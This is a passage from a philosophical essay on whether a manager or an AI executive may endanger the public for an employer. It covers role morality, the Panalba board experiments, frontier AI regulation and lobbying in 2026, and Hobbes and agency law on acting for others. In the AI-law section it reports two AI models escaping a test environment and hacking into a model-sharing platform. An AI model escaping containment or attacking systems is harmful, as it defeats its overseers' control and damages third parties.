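An institutional defence holds that a system of partisans produces good results overall, even when individual partisans do harm. Applbaum objects that the designers of a system only allow harmful acts, whereas practitioners commit them, and an act that is not wrong to allow may be wrong to do. A defender can reply that some institutions work only if participants keep to their roles. This is plausible for criminal defence, but it is hard to see how the market would work less well if chemical plants replaced their worn valves.

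The last defence appeals to legitimate authority. Applbaum discusses President Nixon's order during the Watergate scandal to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating him. Some officials refused, and Applbaum thinks that obeying violated citizens' political liberties. He expects office-holders to judge both whether an order is legitimate and what it requires. Critics worry that government would stop functioning if every official obeyed only the orders he agreed with. But even if the critics are right, the defence depends on who is subject to the authority. A court has authority over the people it sentences, whereas the plant's owner has authority over her manager but not over the neighbours.

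Applbaum writes "ordinarily" because he allows exceptions. He looks for reasons that each burdened person would accept if she were reasonable, and he thinks some violations could pass this test, such as when banning them would leave some people worse off and nobody better off. He also concedes that his objections rest on a moral theory. If morality were only adding up benefits and burdens, there would be no deep objection to a profession whose benefits equaled its burdens. The plant manager's decision would still be unjustified, because five expected deaths outweigh $2 million. An AI executive who expected enormous public benefits might be justified, but by those benefits rather than by his role.

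### Russell's three models

Russell thinks that roles have some moral importance, which Applbaum might seem to deny. He distinguishes three accounts of how a role affects what its holder should do. On the *balancing model*, a role adds reasons, which its holder must weigh against all the reasons that apply to everyone. On the *shielding model*, a legitimate role has its own moral code, and reasons from outside the role don't apply while its holder is acting in it. On the *filtering model*, which Russell prefers, a role excludes some outside reasons but not others.

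He tests them on the case of Linda Keen, who led Canada's nuclear safety regulator. In November 2007 inspectors found that a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators for its cooling pumps. The reactor made medical isotopes for tens of millions of scans and cancer treatments a year, and hospitals soon began to run short of them. Keen put the risk of a major failure at 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the limit in international standards, and refused to approve a restart. She said her commission had no authority to consider isotopes. Parliament unanimously overruled her, and the government dismissed her soon afterwards.

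Russell assumes Parliament weighed the two risks correctly and still thinks Keen was right to refuse. The balancing model cannot easily explain this, because it would have required her to weigh the isotope supply too. David Luban, who defends that model for lawyers, tried to use it to justify Armani and Belge's silence. His critics replied that an anonymous call to the police would have helped the parents and done little damage to legal confidentiality.

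Balancing is nonetheless the easiest model to apply to the plant. The manager's duty to the owner gives him a reason to save her $2 million, but the risk to 500 lives plainly outweighs it. The chief executive of an AI company deciding whether to shorten a model's safety tests would have to consider the danger to the public, any good an earlier release would do, and his investors' returns. He might decide to go ahead, but he could not treat the danger as outside his responsibility, and his investors' returns would probably matter little compared with the other two considerations.

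The shielding model would help both men much more. If the plant manager's position is legitimate and its rules allow the old valve, nobody may criticise him by appeal to the neighbours' safety. If neither the law nor the company sets a testing standard for AI models, the executive may release a barely tested one with a clear conscience. Hardly anyone accepts this, not even people who sound like defenders of the model. The British civil servant Michael Quinlan wrote that only a foolish critic ignores the necessities of a person's role, but he made exceptions for honesty and for "gratuitous hurt to other people". Milton Friedman held that managers must stay within ethical custom. Anyone who allows such exceptions needs to explain them, and the shielding model provides no explanation.

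Russell bases the filtering model on Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Raz imagines a soldier, Jeremy, whose commander orders him to take a tradesman's van. Jeremy should obey even if he thinks the order unwise, because the order excludes acting on his own view of what would be best. If the commander ordered him to torture the tradesman, he should refuse, because the order does not reach that far. What a role permits then depends on how far its exclusions reach, and Russell thinks we have to settle that role by role.

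For managers, he takes Joseph Heath's theory as the best available example. Heath holds that managers may set aside many ordinary concerns, including some about fairness and compassion, because competition works better when they do. A manager may cut prices even if this ruins a family shop, but may not agree with rivals to keep prices high, because that defeats the purpose of markets. The same reasoning counts against the plant's manager. Ignoring a competitor's hardship helps bring prices down to what goods cost to produce, but ignoring a danger to the neighbours only shifts part of the cost on to them. An AI executive could likewise disregard that his new model will bankrupt a rival, but this would not justify disregarding a catastrophe.

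Keen also refused to look at the whole picture, but her case does not support the manager, because she excluded the benefits of endangering the public and he wants to exclude the danger. Parliament could also correct her mistake before anyone died, as it did by restarting the reactor. If the manager is mistaken, the neighbours may not find out until the valve fails.

Russell further weakens the manager's defence by distinguishing compulsory exclusions, like Keen's, from optional ones. His example of an optional exclusion is the tobacco lobbyist in the film *Thank You for Smoking*, whose job lets him disregard the harm that cigarettes do but leaves him free to choose his methods. Russell grants that the lobbyist acts within his rights but says we may still criticise how he uses them. Managers usually have wide discretion over how to serve shareholders, and one who has it cannot truthfully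 claim that his role forced him to choose the most dangerous option.

### What makes the lawyer's case persuasive

The witness in the warehouse trial has protections that do not depend on the defence lawyer's conscience. The prosecutor can question her again and point out that the street was well lit. The judge can stop abusive or irrelevant questions, and the jury decides whom to believe. If she were later charged with a crime, she could have a lawyer who would defend her in the same way. The harm she risks is also limited to an unpleasant afternoon and perhaps a damaged reputation.

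Lawyers are the professionals most often cited for their loyalty, but their duties to clients also contain limits that favour outsiders. *Understanding the Complex Loyalty of Lawyers* notes that many doctrines restrict zealous advocacy to protect non-clients or the public. The American Bar Association's current model rules let a lawyer reveal a client's secrets to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm. That exception would not have applied to Garrow's lawyers, because his victims were already dead. It is uncertain whether a 1 in 100 chance would count as "reasonably certain".

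Rival firms only weakly resemble an opposing lawyer for the plant's manager. They will punish him for charging too much, but they have no reason to speak up for his neighbours and may be tempted to neglect their own valves. A safety regulator could serve as the judge if it knew about the valve and had the power to act. The neighbours have no representative when he decides, and they don't have an equal chance to do to him what he does to them.

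An AI executive is in a worse position than a lawyer in one respect. Opposing lawyers can correct each other's exaggerations, but when two companies each shorten their safety tests to keep up with the other, the public bears both risks. Competitors might publicise one another's failures, which would be a real check, but only after release. The executive may say that if he holds back, a more careless company will get there first, but that argument would be just as relevant if he had no investors.

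### The Panalba experiments

A well-known series of experiments measured the psychological pull of a role, which is separate from its moral force. In *Social Irresponsibility in Management*, Armstrong (1977) had groups of management students and executives play the board of Upjohn, an American drug company, in a case based on real events. Upjohn sold an antibiotic called Panalba, which brought in about $18 million a year, 12 per cent of the company's American gross income. According to the briefing, Panalba caused an estimated 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year, and rival drugs offered the same benefits at about the same price without the serious side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to ban Panalba.

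Each group had 45 minutes to choose among five options, ranging from recalling the drug at once to marketing it as hard as possible while using legal, political and other means to prevent the ban. Armstrong classed the last option as highly irresponsible and only the recall as not irresponsible. He gave 71 people a questionnaire describing the case and a company that had fought the ban, and 97 per cent called the company's decision socially irresponsible. Only 2 per cent said they would have made the same decision as chairman.

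The control groups received the background and seven individual roles, with no instruction to maximise profit. In a second condition, the players also read that the board had resolved in 1950 to represent the stockholders, and they saw what each option would cost stockholders. The other two conditions used what Armstrong called the stakeholder role. In one, the 1950 resolution committed the board to consider every group that contributed to the firm. In the other, the board included representatives of customers, employees, suppliers and the local community. In both, the players saw figures for the losses to customers and employees as well as stockholders.

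| Condition | Groups | Fought the ban | Intermediate options | Recalled the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 57 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Stockholder role | 41 | 76% | 24% | 0% |
| Stakeholder role, by board resolution | 57 | 23% | 65% | 12% |
| Stakeholder role, by representation | 59 | 22% | 49% | 29% |

In the figures Armstrong invented for the case, fighting the ban would save stockholders $16 million compared with a recall and cost customers $33.8 million. Groups that were shown these wider losses but kept the same role did no better, and their decisions were slightly worse, though not significantly so. Before the exercise, 76 per cent of the 268 people Armstrong asked said that as managers they would follow the stakeholder role, and 21 per cent the stockholder role.

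The results have limits as evidence about real boards. The players came from management courses, no jobs or patients were at risk, and Armstrong ran about 40 per cent of the sessions himself, although sessions run by others gave similar results. Three of the seven control roles began with a favourable view of Panalba. The representative board replaced most of the insiders with outsiders, one of whom accepted the evidence against the drug, so its better record may be due as much to its membership as to how the members understood their duty. Yet the real Upjohn did fight the ban, through a court injunction and political pressure, and it kept selling Panalba abroad after withdrawing it in the United States in March 1970.

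None of this shows that the players' roles permitted what they did, because the percentages would be the same whether a role makes an act right or makes a wrong easier to commit. Some of Armstrong's players misread the evidence to make the harm look smaller, and others said they were only following their role. Armstrong found the second explanation suspect because many players given the stakeholder role had not followed it. The experiments may support an excuse, since we might blame a director less if nearly everyone in the same position would have done the same thing.

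A defender of the shielding model could say that the boards had different codes, so fighting the ban was right for one and wrong for the other. But then whether patients had a complaint would depend on a resolution the directors had passed about their own duties, even though the patients and the deaths were the same in both cases. A board can decide whom it will serve, but it cannot waive other people's claims by resolution. The stakeholder resolution also left people out, because it told directors to consider only groups that contributed to the firm, not society in general. An AI company that adopted it could still overlook people who had never used or worked on its models.

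The groups that fought the ban also gave up the best argument for a narrow role. A defence lawyer can leave the question of guilt to the jury because he does not control the verdict. In the Panalba case, the player acting as company president learned that a judge he knew personally was willing to block the FDA. Directors who use that judge's help cannot claim that they looked after the company and left patients' safety to the regulator.

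## The view that protecting the public is the state's job

A manager who leaves the neighbours' safety to a regulator and does not interfere has a more respectable defence than the directors in Armstrong's experiment who used a friendly judge to block a regulator. He can say that his job is to look after the owner's money and that the government's job is to look after the neighbours. This defence relies on a *division of moral labour*, which assigns different moral tasks to different institutions. If the defence works, the first step of the argument fails wherever the law allows a risk.

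### The case for leaving it to the state

Suppose the chemical plant also gives off a little sulphur dioxide, and an environmental agency has capped the amount. The agency has measured the air across the county, counted the other plants, and heard from residents with asthma and workers afraid for their jobs. The manager knows mainly about his own plant. If he emitted only a tenth of what the agency allows, he might spend a great deal of the owner's money and hardly change the air. Another manager might care more about jobs and decide that the cap was too strict. Residents can vote out the politicians who appointed the agency, but not the managers. Milton Friedman complained in 1970 that executives who spend shareholders' money on social causes are in effect taxing them without a mandate from voters.

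The cap also applies to every plant at once. A manager who cleaned up alone might lose customers to a competitor who did not, and the dirtier plant would then make more of the county's chemicals.

John Rawls gave the division of labour a deeper basis. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and later essays, he argued that principles of justice apply first to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions and the way they fit together. Many fair bargains can, over the years, produce an unfair distribution of wealth that none of the bargainers intended or could have foreseen. Taxation and property law can correct this, so people and firms may pursue their own ends within the rules, confident that other institutions are making the corrections.

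Thomas Nagel's *Equality and Partiality* (1991) starts from a conflict inside each person. We care most about our own lives and the people close to us, but we can also see that everyone's life matters equally. On Nagel's account, good institutions can take on much of our responsibility to treat everyone's life as equally important, so a nurse who pays her taxes can spend Saturday with her children without having abandoned the poor. According to a review published by the Carnegie Council, there are similar tensions in Samuel Scheffler's work, and he looks to politics to resolve them.

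In his symposium with Munoz-Dardé, Scheffler describes the division of moral labour as a strategy for accommodating diverse values and denies that it is "an apology for economic self-interest". Munoz-Dardé's reply, *Equality and Division* (2005), questions whether equality is valuable in itself. They are arguing about justice in how institutions distribute things, whereas the plant's neighbours object to the danger the owner puts them in, not to her greater wealth.

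Rawls did not leave that complaint to institutions. He held that people have natural duties to one another whatever institutions they live under, including a duty not to injure others and a duty to support just institutions and help set up missing ones when this is not too burdensome. He divided the labour between institutions and individuals because nobody can tell from a single sale whether the distribution of wealth is fair. That reason does not apply to the valve, because the manager can tell from the figures that it is dangerous.

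A defender of this view can reply that the state also has to settle what counts as endangering someone. Everyone puts other people at some risk, by driving to work or lighting a stove, and we need a public standard of how much is too much. A driver who keeps to a sensible speed limit does not wrong the pedestrians she passes, even though a lower limit would save some of them. This reply is good and probably covers most of what an ordinary company does, but it works only where somebody has set a sensible limit and can enforce it.

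### When the arrangement breaks down

A manager who leaves the neighbours' safety to the state is like a parent who reads a book at a swimming pool because there is a lifeguard. The parent counts on the lifeguard being there, seeing the water, and reaching a child in time, with nobody stopping her. The manager similarly relies on there being an agency that is responsible for the hazard, knows about it, can act before people die, and has not been disabled by the companies it regulates.

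When the agency is missing, the manager does not become the government, just as parents must watch their children when the lifeguard goes home but do not have to run the pool. He is no better qualified than before to decide how much danger the public should accept for the sake of jobs or cheaper chemicals. But he needs no special knowledge or mandate to replace a valve that he knows is worn. Even when an agency is there to protect the public, he has a duty not to endanger people.

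His other duties depend on what has gone wrong. If the inspectors do not know about the valve, he can send them the figures. If they know but cannot come for six months, he can shut the line down until they do. If there is no agency, he can take the precautions a competent one would demand and press for one to be created. If the industry controls the agency, its approval is weak evidence that the plant is safe. A manager who helped to weaken the agency is in the worst position, because he would be blaming it for a failure he helped to cause.

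Caution can also harm people. If the plant makes the chlorine that keeps the town's water clean, closing it could kill more people than the valve would. The manager would then have to compare dangers to the public, which he is supposed to be unfit to do. He can put the choice to the town council or the health authority, but if there is no time he has to make it himself. Either way, the owner's $2 million should not be the deciding factor, because the choice is between two dangers to the public.

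### Silence and licence

An act can be lawful because no legislator has thought about it. If no rule covers worn valves, the manager may lawfully leave one in place, but nobody has judged that the neighbours should bear the risk. Legislators may also have failed to make a rule because they could not agree, or because a lobby stopped the bill. A manager who says "the law allows it" in these cases is treating the lack of a rule as a decision by legislators to permit the act.

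An explicit licence is better evidence. Suppose inspectors study the figures, hold a public hearing and approve the valve for another year. The manager can say that competent people have looked at the danger, and he has a good excuse if they made a mistake he could not have spotted. But he has a justification only if the state could release him from the neighbours' claims, which the plant's owner had no power to do.

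A state licence can probably sometimes make it permissible for a manager to expose neighbours to a risk. The state has an authority over the neighbours that the owner lacks. The neighbours can vote and speak at the hearing, and they benefit from similar rules for every other plant, road and power line. If everyone accepts small risks on fair terms, a licence can settle those terms, and a manager who keeps to it may wrong nobody. But Locke's limit on legislatures applies to inspectors too. If an inspector licensed the owner to leave the worn valve in place just to save money, the risk would therefore be lawful but still wrong. A licence would also lose its moral force if the applicant had hidden the figures.

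A licence for a frontier AI model would raise a further problem, because the officials who grant it would answer to the voters of one country or bloc. The catastrophes that the companies warn about would cross borders. A farmer in Malawi has no vote or hearing in California or Brussels, so even a careful licence from either place would not settle what he is owed.

### Frontier AI law in December 2026

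Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has enforced the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that it can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to the market. The EU has postponed the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" systems,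 such as recruitment tools and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Courts cannot enforce the accord, which is voluntary.

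The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would go further. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but that the shape of any AI legislation remains unclear.

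The European, Californian and New York laws do not require a company to get official approval before it releases a model. An executive who has published a safety framework and reported incidents has met his legal duties, but no official has decided that the public should bear the remaining risk.

Officials also know much less about the models than the companies do. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unmitigated?* that AI regulation depends on work inside companies, because only a company can identify, assess and manage the risks of its own systems. They searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of AI risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. The sample leaves out several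 unlisted frontier companies, and a company may manage a risk without mentioning it in public.

The AI Office can request information from model providers, so it does not have to rely on public documents. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office has 38 people on its safety team and 34 on its regulation and compliance team. These staff can question the companies but cannot do the companies' safety work for them.

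The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the dangers of their AI systems, and officials check the results. The law therefore makes executives partly responsible for protecting the public, and an executive who says that safety is the regulator's job is denying a duty that the regulator enforces.

State protection can also come too late. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The European Commission gained its powers to enforce the Act days later. Because the models escaped during a test, a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the attack, and officials receive incident reports only after the event. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could cover internal use, but only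 if the Secretary had spotted the danger first. Legislation is slower still. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, objecting to a proposed three-year block on state rules because "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

### What the companies lobbied for

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That total includes money from opposing sides. Public First, which has funding from Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, whose backers include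 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million in support of light-touch federal rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million, then dropped a second gift of the same size after OpenAI employees protested.

The protests followed a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won in November, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law. OpenAI had opposed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, arguing that such rules should be federal. The governor vetoed that bill, and Anthropic endorsed the successor that became law.

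Much of the technology industry also wants a single federal rulebook that would override state laws. The trade group CCIA has campaigned for one, and it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, which he signed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A strong national standard could protect people better than fifty different ones, but overriding state laws before Congress has passed such a standard would leave the public with less protection. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act originally barred new state obligations in three areas, including audits and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors proposed letting stronger state laws survive.

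Opponents of state rules have had some success. After xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the state replaced it before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes a privacy group's judgement that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Fiefia's frontier AI bill died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

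The industry has not captured every regulator, and its members disagree with one another. But a federal bill has to pass both houses and avoid a presidential veto, so, as NDTV Profit observes, a determined opponent can stop or weaken one more easily than supporters can pass it. An executive whose company paid to block a rule cannot treat its absence as the public's decision. The public is no safer if the company fought for the rule, but the executive is less to blame.

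Executives in that position can reply that they have asked for regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Public First plans to seek federal laws in 2027 that let states make their own, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026). But a column linked from the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* calls the big firms' proposals "tantamount to self-regulation".

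If the request is sincere, though, and the rules would be good ones, the executive deserves some credit under Rawls's duty to help set up just institutions. He may also have an answer to the charge of hypocrisy. A rich man who campaigns for higher taxes need not pay extra voluntarily, since his payment alone would achieve little and the burden is fair only if others share it. The executive may say the same about slowing down while his rivals carry on.

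But a man who campaigns for a law against drunk driving may not drive drunk while he waits for it to pass. Staying sober protects the people on his road even if other drivers don't. Much of what a good law would require of the companies is similar. A company can contain its test agents, let outsiders audit its precautions and tell officials promptly when something goes wrong, whatever its rivals do. Delaying a release is closer to the tax case, but only if a rival would soon release something just as dangerous. The executive's defence is then that holding back would be futile, and he would have to show this.

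An executive who says that the public needs new laws admits that the state is not yet protecting it. Until those laws pass, he cannot appeal to a division of labour that leaves the public's safety to the state.

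## The view that the wrong belongs to the person acted for

A manager who finds no permission in his role or in the law can still argue that the owner, not he, wronged the neighbours by endangering them, because she gave the order and he only carried it out. He can then grant that she had no permission to pass on to him and still deny the argument's fifth step, that the neighbours' claims bind him too. Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of this view in *Leviathan* (1651).

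### Hobbes on actors and authors

In Chapter 16 of the book, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes takes the Latin word *persona*, which meant a mask or disguise on the stage, and extends it to anyone who speaks or acts for another, such as an attorney or a deputy. He calls the representative the actor, and the person who owns the representative's words and actions the author. Springborg (2007), in *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives*, notes that neither earlier version of Hobbes's political theory has a counterpart to this chapter.

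Much of the chapter is about agreements. If a steward with authority to buy hay settles a price with a farmer, his employer owes the money as if she had made the bargain herself. If he goes beyond his authority, she owes nothing. If he made the authority up, he alone is bound.

Hobbes then makes a stronger claim about the law of nature, by which he means the rules that reason shows people they need to live in peace, such as keeping agreements and avoiding cruelty. If the actor has already covenanted to obey the author, and the author commands something against the law of nature, Hobbes says that the author breaks that law and the actor does not, because the action "is not his". The actor would break it by refusing, since one of these laws forbids breach of covenant.

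The plant's manager promised to follow the owner's instructions, and she told him to leave the valve alone. On this account, leaving it alone was her act, so the neighbours have a complaint against her but not against him. He could have done wrong only by disobeying her.

Hobbes gives his reason in one sentence, but it is easy to fill in. People answer for the acts they own, and a person can own an act by authorising it as well as by performing it. Once the actor has covenanted to obey, he no longer has the choice that would make the act his. Hobbes also had a political use for the idea. He was about to argue that subjects authorise everything their sovereign does, and he thought a state would soon collapse if every official and soldier answered for the justice of every command.

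The view applies to the manager only if he has a valid covenant to obey this particular order and leaving a worn valve in place is the kind of act that someone else can own.

Hobbes's own account makes it hard to show that an owner can authorize a manager to wrong others. He defines authority as a right to do an act, and says that a person acts by authority when he has a licence "from him whose right it is". An owner with no right to endanger her neighbours therefore has no authority to give. This is very nearly the nemo dat principle, that no one can give what they do not have. The limit does not apply outside the state, where Hobbes thinks people have a right to everything, even to one another's bodies, but under a government they have given up that right. Chapter 14 of Leviathan adds that someone who has transferred a right to one person today cannot transfer it to another tomorrow, so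 the second promise is void. Whether or not wrongful promises bind in general, a manager who already owes his fellow citizens obedience to the law cannot, on these terms, bind himself to an employer to break it.

Chapter 27, on crimes and excuses, is even more damaging. Hobbes says that when a man breaks the law on someone else's authority, the person who authorised him cannot complain, because he would be accusing his instrument of his own act. But the man has no excuse against a third person he injures, because author and actor are both criminals. Hobbes makes an exception for commands from the sovereign, which does not cover the owner of a chemical plant.

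A manager could still rely on chapter 16 where no law covers what he did. The neighbours could then appeal only to the law of nature, and Hobbes would attribute the breach to the owner. Much of what happens inside a frontier AI company before it releases a model is also not covered by law. In such cases, the defence depends on whether an act like the manager's can belong to somebody else.

### Which acts another person can own

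Some acts done on another person's behalf plainly count as that person's own. If my lawyer signs a lease for me, I am the tenant. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, describes an agent as an extension of the principal's legal personality in dealings with others, not a substitute for her. Edlich and Vandieken, in *Acting on Behalf of Another*, say instead that a representative replaces the other person for certain purposes, taking up her position and acting on her claims, duties and powers. On both accounts, an agent's acts can count as someone else's.

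Both accounts also limit a representative to the claims, duties and powers that the person represented has. For Edlich and Vandieken, the claim, duty or power must exist and belong to the person represented. A lawyer cannot collect a debt for her client if nobody owes the client money. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) similarly lets an individual act through an agent only if she would have the legal capacity to act in person. A child too young to make a binding contract cannot make one by sending an adult to sign it.

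Signing, voting and apologising can belong to the person represented because authority is part of what makes them the acts they are. If a stranger signs away my house without my authority, the house is still mine. By contrast, a manager who leaves a worn valve in place puts the neighbours in the same danger whether he has the owner's authority, has misunderstood her or has never met her. Her order makes her responsible too, but the act does not depend on it, so the act is still his.

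Hobbes's view is most plausible for speech. An interpreter who translates a minister's threat has not threatened anybody, and we would think it odd for the other side to resent her. But she would bear some blame if she knowingly relayed an order to shoot prisoners, because she would be helping the minister, even though the words were not hers.

Edlich and Vandieken also separate whether a representative's act is valid from whether she should have done it. If a lawyer signs a contract she should not have signed, it still binds her client, and she is still to blame. So Hobbes's inference from "this counts as the author's act" to "the actor did nothing wrong" fails even for the acts that suit his theory.

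One of their examples shows how a person can represent someone without losing her own voice. Laura comes home in a foul mood, and when her neighbour Alfred bumps into her on the stairs, she insults and pushes him. Her partner Trish apologises to him for her, then turns to Laura and tells her that it wasn't right. Trish speaks for Laura and still stands up for Alfred. Hobbes could have made this point himself, since he quotes Cicero's remark that he bore three persons at once: his own, his adversary's and the judge's. In the same way, the plant's manager can represent the owner at the bank and still be personally answerable for what he does to the neighbours.

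The owner may well be more to blame than the manager, and Hobbes's view is attractive because she seems to be the real culprit, but her guilt does not remove his. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that someone who intentionally creates the conditions for another person's free act, and so causes it, can be fully blameworthy for that act without being the only one who is. Blame need not be divided like a restaurant bill, where each diner pays less because the other pays something, and an owner who orders a killing does not relieve the killer of part of the blame.

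### When the principal does have a permission

In the cases so far, the owner has lacked the permission that the manager wanted. Even when the owner has it, it may be of no use to the manager.

Suppose the valve has failed and closing it by hand would probably kill whoever did it. The owner, who is standing next to it, may refuse, because morality seldom requires people to die for strangers. The manager can close it safely from a panel in the next building, but she tells him not to bother. He cannot excuse himself by saying that she was allowed to leave it open. She was allowed to because closing it by hand would probably have killed her, and closing it from the panel requires no sacrifice from anyone.

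Bodyguards are a harder case, because the principal's life is at stake. Robert Nozick imagined that you are at the bottom of a well when a villain throws an innocent man down it. The falling man will crush you unless you destroy him with a ray gun. Jonathan Quong has argued that you may fire, because each of us may give special weight to our own life. It is less clear that your bodyguard may fire for you. He is choosing between two innocent people, neither of whom is himself, and perhaps he should not take sides. But Cécile Fabre has argued that a victim can transfer her permission to kill to a rescuer. This view has some appeal, because otherwise only those strong enough to defend themselves could be defended.

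If Fabre is right, the bodyguard may do for you what you may do for yourself, and if she is wrong, agents sometimes get fewer permissions from their principals than the principals have. Either way, the plant's manager gets no permission to kill from the owner, because the owner herself may not kill an innocent person to save $2 million.

Investors may also favour themselves when they spend their own money, and managers can act on that permission. This is why Mejia lets managers leave charity to the investors. But that permission has no bearing on whether investors may put other people's safety at risk.

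### Agents' liability for their own torts

American law reaches much the same result when an agent injures someone. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "Restatements" of the rules courts have developed, and judges often follow them. Under section 343 of its second Restatement of agency (1958), a principal's command does not excuse an agent who does what would otherwise be a tort. The agent may, however, use a privilege, or permission, that the principal has, or one that he himself holds to protect the principal's interests. He is also protected if the principal owed the injured person no duty, or less than the usual duty of care.

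If a farmer has a right of way across the next farm, her driver may use it, and the neighbour cannot sue him for trespass. If she has no right of way, her order gives him no defence, even if he honestly believed she had that right. An agent may do what the principal's own privileges would have allowed her to do, but her command adds nothing to those privileges.

This is close to the nemo dat principle but goes further, because under section 343 agents can also generally use the permissions their principals have. And the law sometimes excuses people when morality might not. Courts have traditionally required landowners to take less care towards trespassers than towards guests, and a landowner's agent may benefit from that rule whether or not it is a good one.

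The third Restatement has no such list of exceptions in the rule itself. Business Law Today explains that section 7.01 of the Restatement makes an agent liable to a third party whom his tort harms, even if he was acting for someone else and whether or not the principal is also liable. It gives the example of a person who carelessly causes a car accident while driving on company business. The Georgia Code's *Individual Liability of Agent by Undertaking, When Exceeding Authority, and for Tort* (2020) contains a provision dating from 1863 that makes an agent responsible for his own tort "whether acting by command of his principal or not".

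Employers are also liable for torts that their employees commit in the course of their work, so the victim can sue both. Open Casebook's *Tort Liability* (2025) gives the example of someone who hires an agent to fight a third person. Both the hirer and the agent are liable for the damage.

The principal's order does affect who ultimately pays. According to Saylor Academy, an agent must normally reimburse a principal who has had to pay for his tort, but not if she directed him to commit it. The owner of the plant could not order the manager to leave the valve and then recover the damages from him. Hobbes made the same distinction in chapter 27, where the order protects the actor against the author but not against the person he injures.

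An Iowa court considered something like the manager's defence after an explosion, probably of stray propane, destroyed a house in Richland on Labor Day 1999, killing seven people and injuring six others. Survivors and the estates of the dead sued, among others, a farm co-operative that managed the company that had supplied the propane, alleging that the co-operative had failed to warn customers to install gas detectors. The trial court threw out the claim because the plaintiffs had not shown that the co-operative did anything outside its duties as a manager.

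The Iowa Supreme Court reversed that decision. In *Estate of Countryman Ex Rel. Taylor v. Farmers Cooperative Ass'n*, Cady (2004) wrote that managers who take part in a tort are liable even when they act for the company and within their role. But holding the job or carrying out general administrative duties is not enough for liability. The court sent the case back for trial without deciding whether the co-operative had done anything wrong.

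The statute in that case also protects a company's owners, who are not liable for its torts merely because they own it. If the wrong belonged to the investors alone, as on Hobbes's view, victims could claim only against the company, which might have no money left after an explosion.

Managers also have a legal duty to obey, which they may cite in their defence, but it covers only lawful instructions. Corporate officers are agents of the company and have to follow the board's lawful directions. DeMott cites a Delaware ruling that the chief executive of Yahoo may have breached her duty by ignoring the board's directions about hiring a second-in-command. DeMott adds that an agent need not tell his principal something if doing so would violate a superior duty to another person, so agency law recognises that some duties to outsiders come first. An agent may also resign at any time, though he may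 owe damages if he breaks his contract.

The word "lawful" gives less guidance where no statute or regulation covers the instruction. An engineer at an AI company whose boss tells her to skip a safety test may not find any rule against it. The instruction might still lead to a tort if the model later injures people, but nobody can be sure of that in advance, so she may have to decide on moral grounds alone whether to refuse.

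### Superior orders

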